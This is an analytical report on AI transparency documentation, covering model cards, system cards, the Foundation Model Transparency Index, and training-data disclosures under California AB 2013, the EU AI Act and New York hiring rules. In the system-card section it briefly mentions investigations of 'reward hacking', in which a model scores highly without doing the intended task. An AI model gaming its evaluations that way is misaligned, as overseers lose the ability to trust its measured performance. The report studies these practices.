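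Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have reduced downloads in the comparison group too. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that became popular for other reasons could have produced much of the increase. The average rise with new cards across the two batches is about 12% when weighted by number of models, but only about 3% when weighted by statistical precision. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), does not mention the trial.

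Later surveys found little connection between a model's documentation and its popularity. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in their cards. Even a clear rise in downloads with longer cards would not show that anyone had learned something from them, since a longer card may simply make a model look better maintained.

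### Where identical passages come from

Hugging Face's own tools encourage developers to use the same wording. In 2022 the company released an updated model card template with a guidebook, and its *User Studies* describes how staff developed the template. They first listed the sections that recurred in the cards of about 100 of the most downloaded models. They then surveyed a small group, including engineers and a lawyer, who found the sections on uses and on risks and limitations hardest to write.

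To help with these sections, the staff collected existing passages on limitations and bias from cards across the site. They picked out wording that recurred often and came from heavily downloaded models, then sorted it by model type. Their card-writing tool suggests the text for the developer's model type, or a default passage if the developer hasn't specified a type. Two developers who accept the same suggestion publish the same warning, even if they trained their models on different data. Wording that was already common also becomes more common because the tool suggests it.

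Hugging Face wanted its *Annotated Model Card Template* to make cards easier for beginners and to prompt experienced authors to add more. The headings probably help. Toma (2025) studied questions that users had asked about models and estimated that a card following a standard template could have answered 42.5% of them. Hugging Face's template includes a prompt for "the known or foreseeable issues stemming from this model", which needs a specific answer, but the suggested text makes it easy to give a generic one. A developer could keep the template's benefit by using its questions and deleting any suggested sentence that nobody has checked against the model.

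Many developers seem to leave the template unfilled. For *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) downloaded nearly 1.6 million Hugging Face cards in December 2025 and counted their words. After they removed common words such as "the", the two most frequent were "information" and "needed", with "optional" and "section" also near the top. They don't explain this, but the most likely source is "More Information Needed", the template's placeholder for an empty field. Their exact counts may be unreliable, because they also list "available" among the words that never occur in any of the cards, which is hard to believe.

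By then, about two thirds of the 2.3 million models on the site had a card, up from 42.8% in 2022. If many of the new cards consist largely of placeholders, disclosure has grown much less than the share of models with cards. A placeholder does at least show readers that the information is missing.

### Varied headings and shared habits

Developers also use many different headings, which makes their cards hard to compare. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in 105 documents, which covered five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and included 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about using a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A person looking for the same fact in two cards may have to read both in full, and a keyword search like the one in Liang and colleagues'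 survey may miss it.

Inconsistent headings are easier to fix than missing facts. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used a language model to rearrange 48 existing cards to fit one template. The median card lost 4.5% of its separate pieces of information, and only 1.9% of all sections contained misplaced text. Such a tool can put two developers' answers under the same heading, but readers still can't compare them on a question that one developer didn't answer.

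Many model cards still omit basic information. *AI Model Cards* (Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, April 2025) reviewed 90 cards for popular models from Hugging Face, Kaggle, Nvidia and Google. Of these, 38 described limitations, 36 included evaluation data or results, 39 described the training data and 23 included information on bias. The shares for limitations (42%) and evaluation (40%) are close to those for the 100 most downloaded models in 2022, so there is little sign of progress, although the samples and methods differ. Five of the Hugging Face cards were practically empty, even though their models were among the site's most downloaded or liked.

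Chae and colleagues report higher figures for 2026. Of their 500 models, 498 had a card and 75.2% had what they call safety-specific fields. But their survey relied on keywords, which cannot distinguish a page of test results from a disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content". They note that safety sections often consist of such disclaimers, with no description of tests or observed failures.

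The same survey suggests that cards vary more between developers than between models. When Chae and colleagues compared the cards' text using embeddings, cards from the same developer tended to cluster together. Toma and colleagues kept only one card per organisation because an organisation's cards often have the same structure and style.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, provides similar evidence. It scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions derived from the EU AI Act, and the totals ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. Eight models tied at 31, including three pairs that differed only in size, such as the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The two Apertus models from the developer Swiss AI were a clear exception, with the larger scoring 38 and the smaller 32.

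Text that a developer reuses across its models can be accurate, since the models may share training data and faults. It can also help someone decide which developer to trust. But it does little to help a user choose between two of that developer's models, as with the virtual-reality apps that shared one privacy policy.

### Facts in linked documents

A fact missing from a card may be in a document the card links to. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) audited 26 models that write code, looking for evidence on 20 topics related to ethical sourcing, such as consent, licensing, energy use and workers' pay. They first read only the cards, then added the technical papers, dataset descriptions and other documents that the cards or their metadata pointed to, 77 documents in all.

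A language model answered five yes/no questions about each topic in each document, starting with whether the document mentioned the topic and ending with whether it gave something a reader could verify, such as a figure or a link. The score was the number of consecutive yes answers, from 0 to 5, so a vague mention scored 1. The language model had to quote a passage for every yes, and its scores exactly matched human scores for an estimated 76% of document-topic pairs.

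The cards contained no evidence for 55% of the combinations of model and topic. When linked documents were included, that share fell to 34% and the average score rose from 1.77 to 2.82. For example, all 26 cards left Hugging Face's carbon emissions field empty, although some of the technical papers reported emissions. A survey of cards alone can therefore make a developer look more secretive than it is, but it also measures what is available to readers who open only the card.

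Linked documents filled few of the gaps about workers. Even counting those documents, 73% of the models had no evidence on fair wages and 85% had none on working conditions. The paper for the model StarCoder was one exception, giving an hourly pay rate of $7.30.

Some linked evidence concerned the wrong model. The card for the largest version of StarCoder2 linked to a paper that reported emissions only for the two smaller versions, yet the audit gave the largest version full marks. In another case, Code Llama's model card reported 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training nine models, while its updated paper reported 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Both figures may be correct, but a reader who found only one could easily misinterpret it. Such mismatches barely changed the averages, but they matter to anyone looking up a single model.

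### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index draws on a wider range of material, including model cards, websites, and reports that companies write for the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company built its flagship model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. For example, one indicator is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed training data, and another is whether it discloses how often it enforces its usage policy.

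Two researchers independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The first scores averaged about 31, so the researchers would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance, which implies a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.75. They discussed and settled their disagreements, then sent each company its draft scores. Companies responded with corrections and further disclosures, and scores rose by 9.71 points on average. The final scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company put into answering.

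The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Some of the changes made it harder to earn points with boilerplate. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development. Part of the fall may therefore be due to stricter scoring of empty statements.

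The 2025 index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so their inclusion accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the project. Anthropic and Mistral stopped submitting reports, so the researchers gathered public information about them instead.

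Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the three highest. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, but the new indicators make it hard to tell how much of those declines came from changes in the companies' behaviour.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is plausible but untested, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which aren't members, were also in the middle group, which averaged 36 points. Companies with similar totals may still disclose different things, because they can earn their points on different indicators.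 Anthropic and OpenAI did disclose much the same things, since Anthropic earned a point on nearly every indicator that OpenAI did, plus some others.

A company's score depends heavily on what the researchers ask. Mamirov and colleagues' *AI Transparency Atlas* gave xAI a score of around 80%, while the index gave it 14 out of 100. The *Atlas* gave 45% of the total weight to safety tests and critical risks, and used language models to judge whether the documentation was detailed. The index has far more questions about training data, computing resources and use after release. The two studies also covered different xAI models, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

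No 2026 edition of the index appears to have come out by early December. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 edition.

### What recurs in system cards

Mamirov and colleagues' notes on the five leading models allow a rough comparison of companies that released models in the same year. Safeguards or dangerous capabilities appear in the notes on all five, but under different names and in different depth. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covered biological risks, cyberattacks and deception, and included tests by several outside organisations. xAI concentrated on whether Grok 4.1 refused harmful requests and resisted attempts to get around its safeguards. Meta gave more attention to Llama 4's environmental footprint.

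Only the notes on Claude 4.5 mention assessments of the model's own welfare, studies of its internal workings and investigations of "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. A company that had not done this work could not truthfully copy those passages. But the notes record only what each company emphasised, so they don't show whether the other four documents covered these subjects, or which sentences the five had in common.

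System cards often contain many test results but too little detail to interpret them. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally published results on their models' capabilities and risks, but many gave limited information about their test methods. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model had already seen.

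No published study seems to have measured text overlap between system cards, whether across one company's releases or between companies. *ES-Trace* comes closest, but it covers model cards for code models. Across 28 pairs of releases from the same model family, cards with more similar text had more similar disclosure scores (a correlation of −0.45 between text similarity and score difference, after adjusting for the number of releases between them). The scores measure how specific the evidence is, not whether it is favourable, so replacing a favourable test result with an equally detailed unfavourable one would not change the score. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, which are separate documents about how they intend to manage severe risks.

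A study of successive system cards would have to code descriptions of tests, results and conclusions separately. If a new card repeats 80% of the previous card's sentences, and the repeated sentences describe the tests while the new ones give the results, the repetition helps readers see whether the model has improved. If the tests have changed but the company repeats its conclusion that the safeguards are adequate, readers have reason to ask whether anyone reconsidered that conclusion. The study should also list the tests the company dropped, because an overlap score would not single them out.

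No one seems to have counted how often system cards report unfavourable results. Researchers could record each test on which a model did worse than its predecessor or behaved in a way the developer had tried to prevent. Such results are unlikely to be boilerplate, since a company has little reason to copy a rival's bad news. Their absence would be harder to interpret, because the model may have done well or the company may have left out the tests on which it did badly. Finding out which would require outside checks of the company's safety claims.

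### Cards written by language models

Developers can now have a language model draft the whole card. Toma and colleagues built MCGenie, a tool that gives a language model the files in a model's repository and any associated paper, and asks it to fill in a standard template. They tested it on the same 48 models whose cards they had rearranged, and compared its drafts with the human-written cards.

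High similarity to the original card is weak evidence that a generated card is accurate. The generated cards averaged about 0.9 in similarity of meaning to the originals, but only 26 of the 48 (54%) were entirely correct. Among the others, the median card had one section with an error. Most errors came from speculation or from citing a source that did not support the statement.

The test covered unusually well-documented models. Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only cards with at least 1,000 words of description. Only 231 of the 926 English-language cards were that long. Associated papers affected the quality of the generated cards more than any other source did. Models with no card often have no paper either, as Liang and colleagues noted of many popular repositories, so MCGenie would have less source material for the models whose developers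 need it most.

Fluent text could hide missing facts in such cases. If a developer never tested a model for bias, an empty field shows that something is missing. A language model could instead fill the field with a statement that the model "may reflect biases present in its training data", which is probably true but gives the reader no information about this particular model. A survey that counts completed sections would record this as an improvement. The generated sections on caveats and recommendations, which require the most judgement, were also less similar to the originals than other sections. Newer language models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't supply results for tests that were never run.

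Two methods from these studies would reduce the risk. Toma and colleagues instructed a language model rearranging existing cards to write "Not available" wherever the original had no relevant information. Xu and colleagues required a supporting quotation for every positive answer and used software to confirm that the quotation was in the source document. A card-writing tool could do both, leaving a field empty unless it can quote a supporting passage. Someone who knows the model would still have to check that the passage describes the right version.

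## What companies published when the law required AI disclosures

Developers choose what to put in a voluntary model card, so a missing fact may only mean that they had other priorities. An omission is harder to excuse when the law requires every company to answer the same questions. California and the EU now require developers to describe their training data, and New York City requires employers to disclose certain hiring tools. These laws differ in how precisely they specify the answers and in how likely anyone is to check them, so comparing them provides a rough test of whether vague laws produce vague disclosures, as critics often say.

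### California's twelve questions

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022. The law includes free systems and does not exempt small companies, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, how the data serve the system's purpose, and the number and types of data points. It must also state whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers, with identities removed). Finally, it must explain how and why the developer processed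 the data, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic (AI-generated) data.

The bill originally required more disclosure. Shen and colleagues traced its progress from its introduction in January 2024. Early revisions expanded the disclosures to cover personal information and changes that developers had made to their data. Opponents then questioned whether the bill was technically feasible, called its key terms vague and argued that it protected trade secrets poorly. In response, a committee replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and the Senate let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. These amendments made the duty vaguer despite the complaints about vagueness, and the final law doesn't define how much detail a high-level summary needs.

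The law firm Goodwin compared the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic in its alert *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company named any dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. Anthropic's statement is longer and follows the statute's numbering. Goodwin quotes parts of it, and so does Johnston's critical newsletter article, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

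| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners' data, and data from users, trainers and researchers | Public web content, third parties' data, and data from users and labelling services |
| Amount | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Types | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data |
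| Copyright | Some data "may be protected" | May include material that others own |
| Personal information | May include it | "Incidentally" present in web data |
| Aggregate consumer information | May include it | May include it if the sources do |
| Processing | "A variety of techniques" | Includes tools that obscure sensitive data |
| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Varies by model; refers readers to the model's card |
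| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

The law requires companies to say whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information and aggregate consumer information. "May include" doesn't tell readers whether they do, and a company could write it without looking at its data. Google wrote more firmly that some of its datasets "include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", but didn't specify which. For copyrighted material, Google, too, wrote "may". According to Shen and colleagues, Google's brief statement covers all its generative AI services, from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini, so readers can't use it to choose between them.

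OpenAI had mostly written its answer about sources before the law took effect. The answer shares 21 consecutive words with the GPT-5 system card OpenAI released in August 2025. The law did lead OpenAI to add some facts, including the order of magnitude of the data and two dates. But the dates are hard to interpret, because OpenAI wrote that it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, yet it had released GPT-3 in 2020. It may have meant only the systems the law covers.

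Smaller developers have followed the statute's structure too. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) numbers its answers to match the law, and QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data* presents the statute's subjects as questions, such as "How much data do you use?" To explain how its datasets served its systems' purpose, Inflection AI cited its mission to unite emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence". That answer is specific to the company but gives readers no information about the data.

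Generic answers may spread further. Goodwin expected many developers to base their statements on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) adds that the lack of official guidance encourages companies to disclose as little as possible.

### Whether AI wrote Anthropic's statement

Johnston argues that Anthropic's statement is entirely AI-generated. The main evidence is that Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified the whole document as AI-generated. Pangram's makers claim it wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000, so Johnston concludes there is a 99.99% chance that AI wrote the statement.

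The share of Pangram's flags that are right depends on both its error rate and how many of these documents AI writes. Suppose AI writes one in ten and Pangram catches 80% of those. Among 10,000 documents, it would correctly flag 800 and, at its claimed error rate, wrongly flag about one, so 99.9% of its flags would be right. Johnston's conclusion therefore holds if that error rate applies to formal text that follows a statute point by point. If Pangram instead wrongly flagged 2% of the human-written documents, it would flag 180 of them, and only 82% of its flags would be right.

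The other clues are weaker. Johnston recognises Claude's habits in the layout, such as dark blue headings and bulleted lists with bold labels, but people use these too. The PDF's title calls the document a draft and includes the letters "ACP", which Johnston tentatively reads as "Agent Communication Protocol". Lawyers also use ACP for "attorney-client privilege", so the title may instead mean that Anthropic's lawyers worked on the text. Claude probably drafted much of the statement, but the evidence doesn't show how carefully people checked it.

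Johnston also gave Claude the text of the law and asked it to write deliberately vague statements for an imaginary AI company. Some of Claude's phrases were nearly identical to Anthropic's. The similarity is only suggestive evidence of authorship, but the exercise is a good test for boilerplate because Claude had only the statute and general knowledge of the industry to work from.

Johnston's criticisms of the content matter more, and they apply whoever wrote it:

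- "Billions of tokens" is a poor guide to the amount of data, since Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens by 2024.
- Anthropic refers readers to its model and system cards for collection periods, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest public model.
- Anthropic hired someone in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. The statement doesn't mention scanned books, unless they count as data from third parties.
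- Litigation revealed that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books, and the company faces a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data. In the statement, it acknowledged only that its data "may include" material that others own.

Even so, Johnston considers Anthropic's statement the longest and, by many measures, the most detailed among its peers.

### xAI's lawsuit and the trade-secret argument

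xAI sued California's attorney general in late December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argued that the law was too vague and compelled it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It did publish a statement, which Popular AI describes as naming broad groups of data, much as OpenAI's does.

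On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He rejected X.AI's trade-secret argument at that stage, according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning on free speech and vagueness. Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech, so California has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. He also held that the law's list of required subjects probably made up for the unclear phrase "high-level summary".

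In the ruling, Judge Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. But Bernal also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would succeed later, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions.

Companies' published statements could supply some of that evidence. Bernal gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data before relying on the model's answers. That consumer couldn't find out from OpenAI's statement, which names no subject area. California's attorney general told the appeals court that the disclosures "will help consumers decide" which model to use, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). But to answer the trade-secret claim, the state's lawyers stress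 that the law requires only high-level descriptions, which help consumers less the more general they are.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. Meanwhile, the law remains in force and the lower-court case is on hold. AI researchers and the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed briefs supporting the law. The researchers argued that undisclosed data can hide problems such as illegal material and test questions that a model has already seen, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

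The trade-secret argument is strongest for the questions about sources, amounts and processing. A developer may learn through expensive trial and error that an obscure source or a way of filtering text improves its model, and a rival that learned this from a disclosure could benefit without paying for the experiments. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI, in its request to block the law, stressed how much time and money developers spend finding good data. xAI later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

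Fear of lawsuits explains the hedging elsewhere better than concern about rivals does. Companies also answer "may" when asked whether their data include any personal information or copyrighted work, though a rival would gain little from knowing. Shen and colleagues point out that full disclosure under AB 2013 can expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims, which carry much heavier penalties. A developer might rationally prefer to risk breaking the disclosure law.

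Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) doubts that developers have many secrets to protect. It argues that the big developers all start from essentially the same public data, so complete lists of their sources would look nearly identical. If so, the lists would help readers understand the industry but not distinguish between companies. This was conjecture, since none of the three companies Open Future examined had published such a list. It also applies only to the public data used in the first, general stage of training. Developers may differ much more in the data they license or commission.

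### The EU's form and the first five documents

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. That phrase is about as vague as California's wording, but in July 2025 the EU's AI Office issued a six-page form that developers must use. In the first part, developers identify themselves and the model, then choose one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.

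The second part covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. Most of these categories have a yes/no question followed by space for a description. Developers that crawl the web also have to summarise the most relevant domain names, which Open Future describes as the top 10% by volume of content. In the last part, developers describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

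Developers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce this duty until a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Open Future found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released models in the EU in the second half of 2025 with only a short passage about training data. All three companies mentioned public, third-party and user data, but none named a specific dataset. They had all signed a code of practice committing them to publish the full summary.

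Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for completed forms in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and only four from anyone else. They also assessed a similarly structured document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model but had not labelled as the required summary.

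The researchers turned the form into 242 checks. Some covered transparency, such as whether an answer was clear and complete, and others usefulness, such as whether readers could easily find and understand it. One researcher scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions counted for more. The researchers left out checks that didn't apply to a model.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
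|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Apertus scored highest because its developers filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply. SpeakLeash lost points for sending readers to separate papers for details of its public datasets. Bria AI got full marks for transparency in six of the eight sections. It trained only on licensed data, and the form requires relatively little information about that kind of data.

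These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not confirm that the answers were true. The second researcher checked the first one's scores instead of scoring independently, so the absence of disagreements is weak evidence that the scoring is reliable.

Phi-4's document resembled the form but left out most of the substance. It scored 87% for transparency on general presentation, 4% on public datasets and zero on crawled data. Under the question about whether the developer used public data, the document reads, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." That sentence doesn't answer the question, and any company could publish it. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024 and had until August 2027 to publish a summary, so the low scores aren't evidence that it broke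 the law.

The other four documents show that developers can complete the form well. Blankvoort and colleagues describe three of the four developers as small organisations that emphasise openness about data, so these documents don't show how a typical large company would complete the form.

### What OpenAI published around the enforcement date

OpenAI published several completed forms as enforcement approached. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, 2026, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30, three days before the AI Office gained its powers. GPT-5.2 had been on the EU market since December 11, 2025, so its summary was more than seven months late. By contrast, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, the day before that model's release. The timing strongly suggests that the prospect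 of enforcement prompted OpenAI to publish.

The summaries contain some facts that OpenAI left out of its California statement. OpenAI named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source of text for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. It also named its own web crawler, GPTBot, and the models that had generated some of its synthetic data. For both GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, it reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images and more than 1 million hours of audio each.

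Most of the wording in the two summaries is identical. Apart from the models' names and the documents' own dates, only five answers differ:

| Question | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Release in the EU | December 11, 2025 | September 3, 2026 |
| Amount of video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| Latest data collection | August 2025 | August 6, 2026 |
| Period of web crawling | About 2018 to August 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
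| OpenAI models that generated data | GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 family | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |

The repeated text helps here because readers can quickly find what changed. One change is that the crawling period for GPT-6 Astra begins in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. The summary doesn't explain this. The early pages may have come from someone else's crawl, or OpenAI may have interpreted the question differently this time.

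The size ranges will soon stop being useful for comparing leading models. GPT-6 Astra is already in the top range for text, images, audio and video, so OpenAI would tick the same four boxes for a successor trained on ten times as much data.

Other answers are much less informative. For the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed only categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", so a publisher can't use the answer to check whether OpenAI crawled its site. OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no on whether it had commercial licensing agreements with rights holders. Its document has a third box for that question, "Other", followed by a description of broad partnerships that may include access to content.

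A literally correct answer can also mislead. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model, and "yes" for interactions with its other products and services. It explained that it may train on data from users of products including ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user who stopped reading at the "no" would wrongly conclude that OpenAI could not use their data for training.

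The AI Office now has to decide whether a developer can list categories when asked for domain names. If the Office allows this, other developers will have little reason to name any domains.

### New York City's hiring notices

New York City's Local Law 144 is more exact about what a disclosure must contain. Since July 2023, the city has enforced rules for employers that use an automated tool to replace or substantially assist human decisions about hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The summary has to include impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

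impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

Few employers posted anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for disclosures from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices (3.3%). These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tool, and one that decides it doesn't can post nothing. An outsider can't tell that employer from one that uses no tool or one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

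The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most tools may meet that standard, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them. Because the employers who published audits were self-selected, their ratios, however precise, are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

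The city did little to find the missing disclosures. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right place. Complaints are also a poor way to detect missing notices, because an applicant who never received one may not know that the employer used a tool.

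### Vague questions and weak enforcement

Some of the disclosures are vague because the legal wording is vague. OpenAI published disclosures under both California and EU rules, and gave far more detail on the EU's form. But the form may not account for all of the difference, because the penalties also differ. According to Shen and colleagues, EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, while the California law that the state would probably use to enforce AB 2013 has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation.

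Comparing answers within the EU form is more convincing, because OpenAI faced the same regulator throughout. OpenAI mostly gave definite answers to questions that offered tick boxes or asked for a date, and general answers to questions that asked for a description. Blankvoort and colleagues found that developers filled in the descriptive fields so differently that the answers were hard to compare, and they recommend more structured questions.

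But a company that doubts anyone will challenge it can answer even a precise question vaguely, or not at all. When the EU asked for domain names, OpenAI supplied categories. New York specified a formula, but most employers in the study posted no results.

Shen and colleagues divide such problems into three gaps. A specification gap exists when the law requires less than is needed to achieve its purpose. A consumer choosing a service that avoids personal data needs only a truthful yes or no, which AB 2013 requires, so better enforcement would help. It would not help an auditor judge whether training data represent the population, because that takes a large random sample of the data, which AB 2013 does not require.

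AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, but California's attorney general can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is difficult even for an author whose book a developer used. Verifying what data a developer used is also technically difficult. Disclosure laws may achieve little in court. From 1998 to 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration secured only two injunctions over misleading food labels.

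An impact gap occurs when accurate information doesn't change behaviour. If every capable model depends on copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no alternative. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. In an example from Shen and colleagues, more products listed sesame as an ingredient after American law required food companies to label it as an allergen, because companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting sesame than for missing it.

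"May include personal information" is a similarly safe answer for an AI developer, since it can hardly be false. A regulator could prevent this answer with a form that offers only "yes", "no" and "we have not checked".

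## What AI risk statements in stock market filings show

American companies' stock market filings show how they write about AI when liability is a serious threat. A company that misleads its shareholders risks far more than the small penalty it could face for answering California's training-data questions vaguely.

### Why the warnings are so broad

The main filing is the 10-K, an annual report to the SEC with the same numbered sections for every company. Item 1 describes the business, and Item 1A lists the risk factors. A false or incomplete 10-K can lead to an SEC case, a shareholder lawsuit or criminal charges.

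Securities class actions typically claim that a company hid bad news from investors, according to Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen's *Lazy Prices* (2018). If an earlier 10-K warned of the problem, the company can reply that investors already knew about the risk. Companies therefore rarely have a reason to delete old warnings. The paper cites research showing that companies revised their cautionary language more when they faced a greater risk of lawsuits, but didn't remove it when that risk fell.

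Broad warnings have a legal limit, because a company can mislead investors by describing a harm as merely possible after it has happened (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). One case the paper cites is Facebook's $100 million settlement with the SEC in 2019 over what it had told investors about the misuse of user data.

### How many companies mention AI

For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks, covering 2020 to 2024 and over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They found that 43% of companies mentioned AI in their 2024 risk factors, up from 4% in 2020. Only about 23% mentioned it in the description of their business.

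The researchers interpret these figures as the share of companies that consider AI a material risk and the share of companies that consider it part of their main business. Both interpretations are generous, because a single passing mention of AI was enough for a company to be counted.

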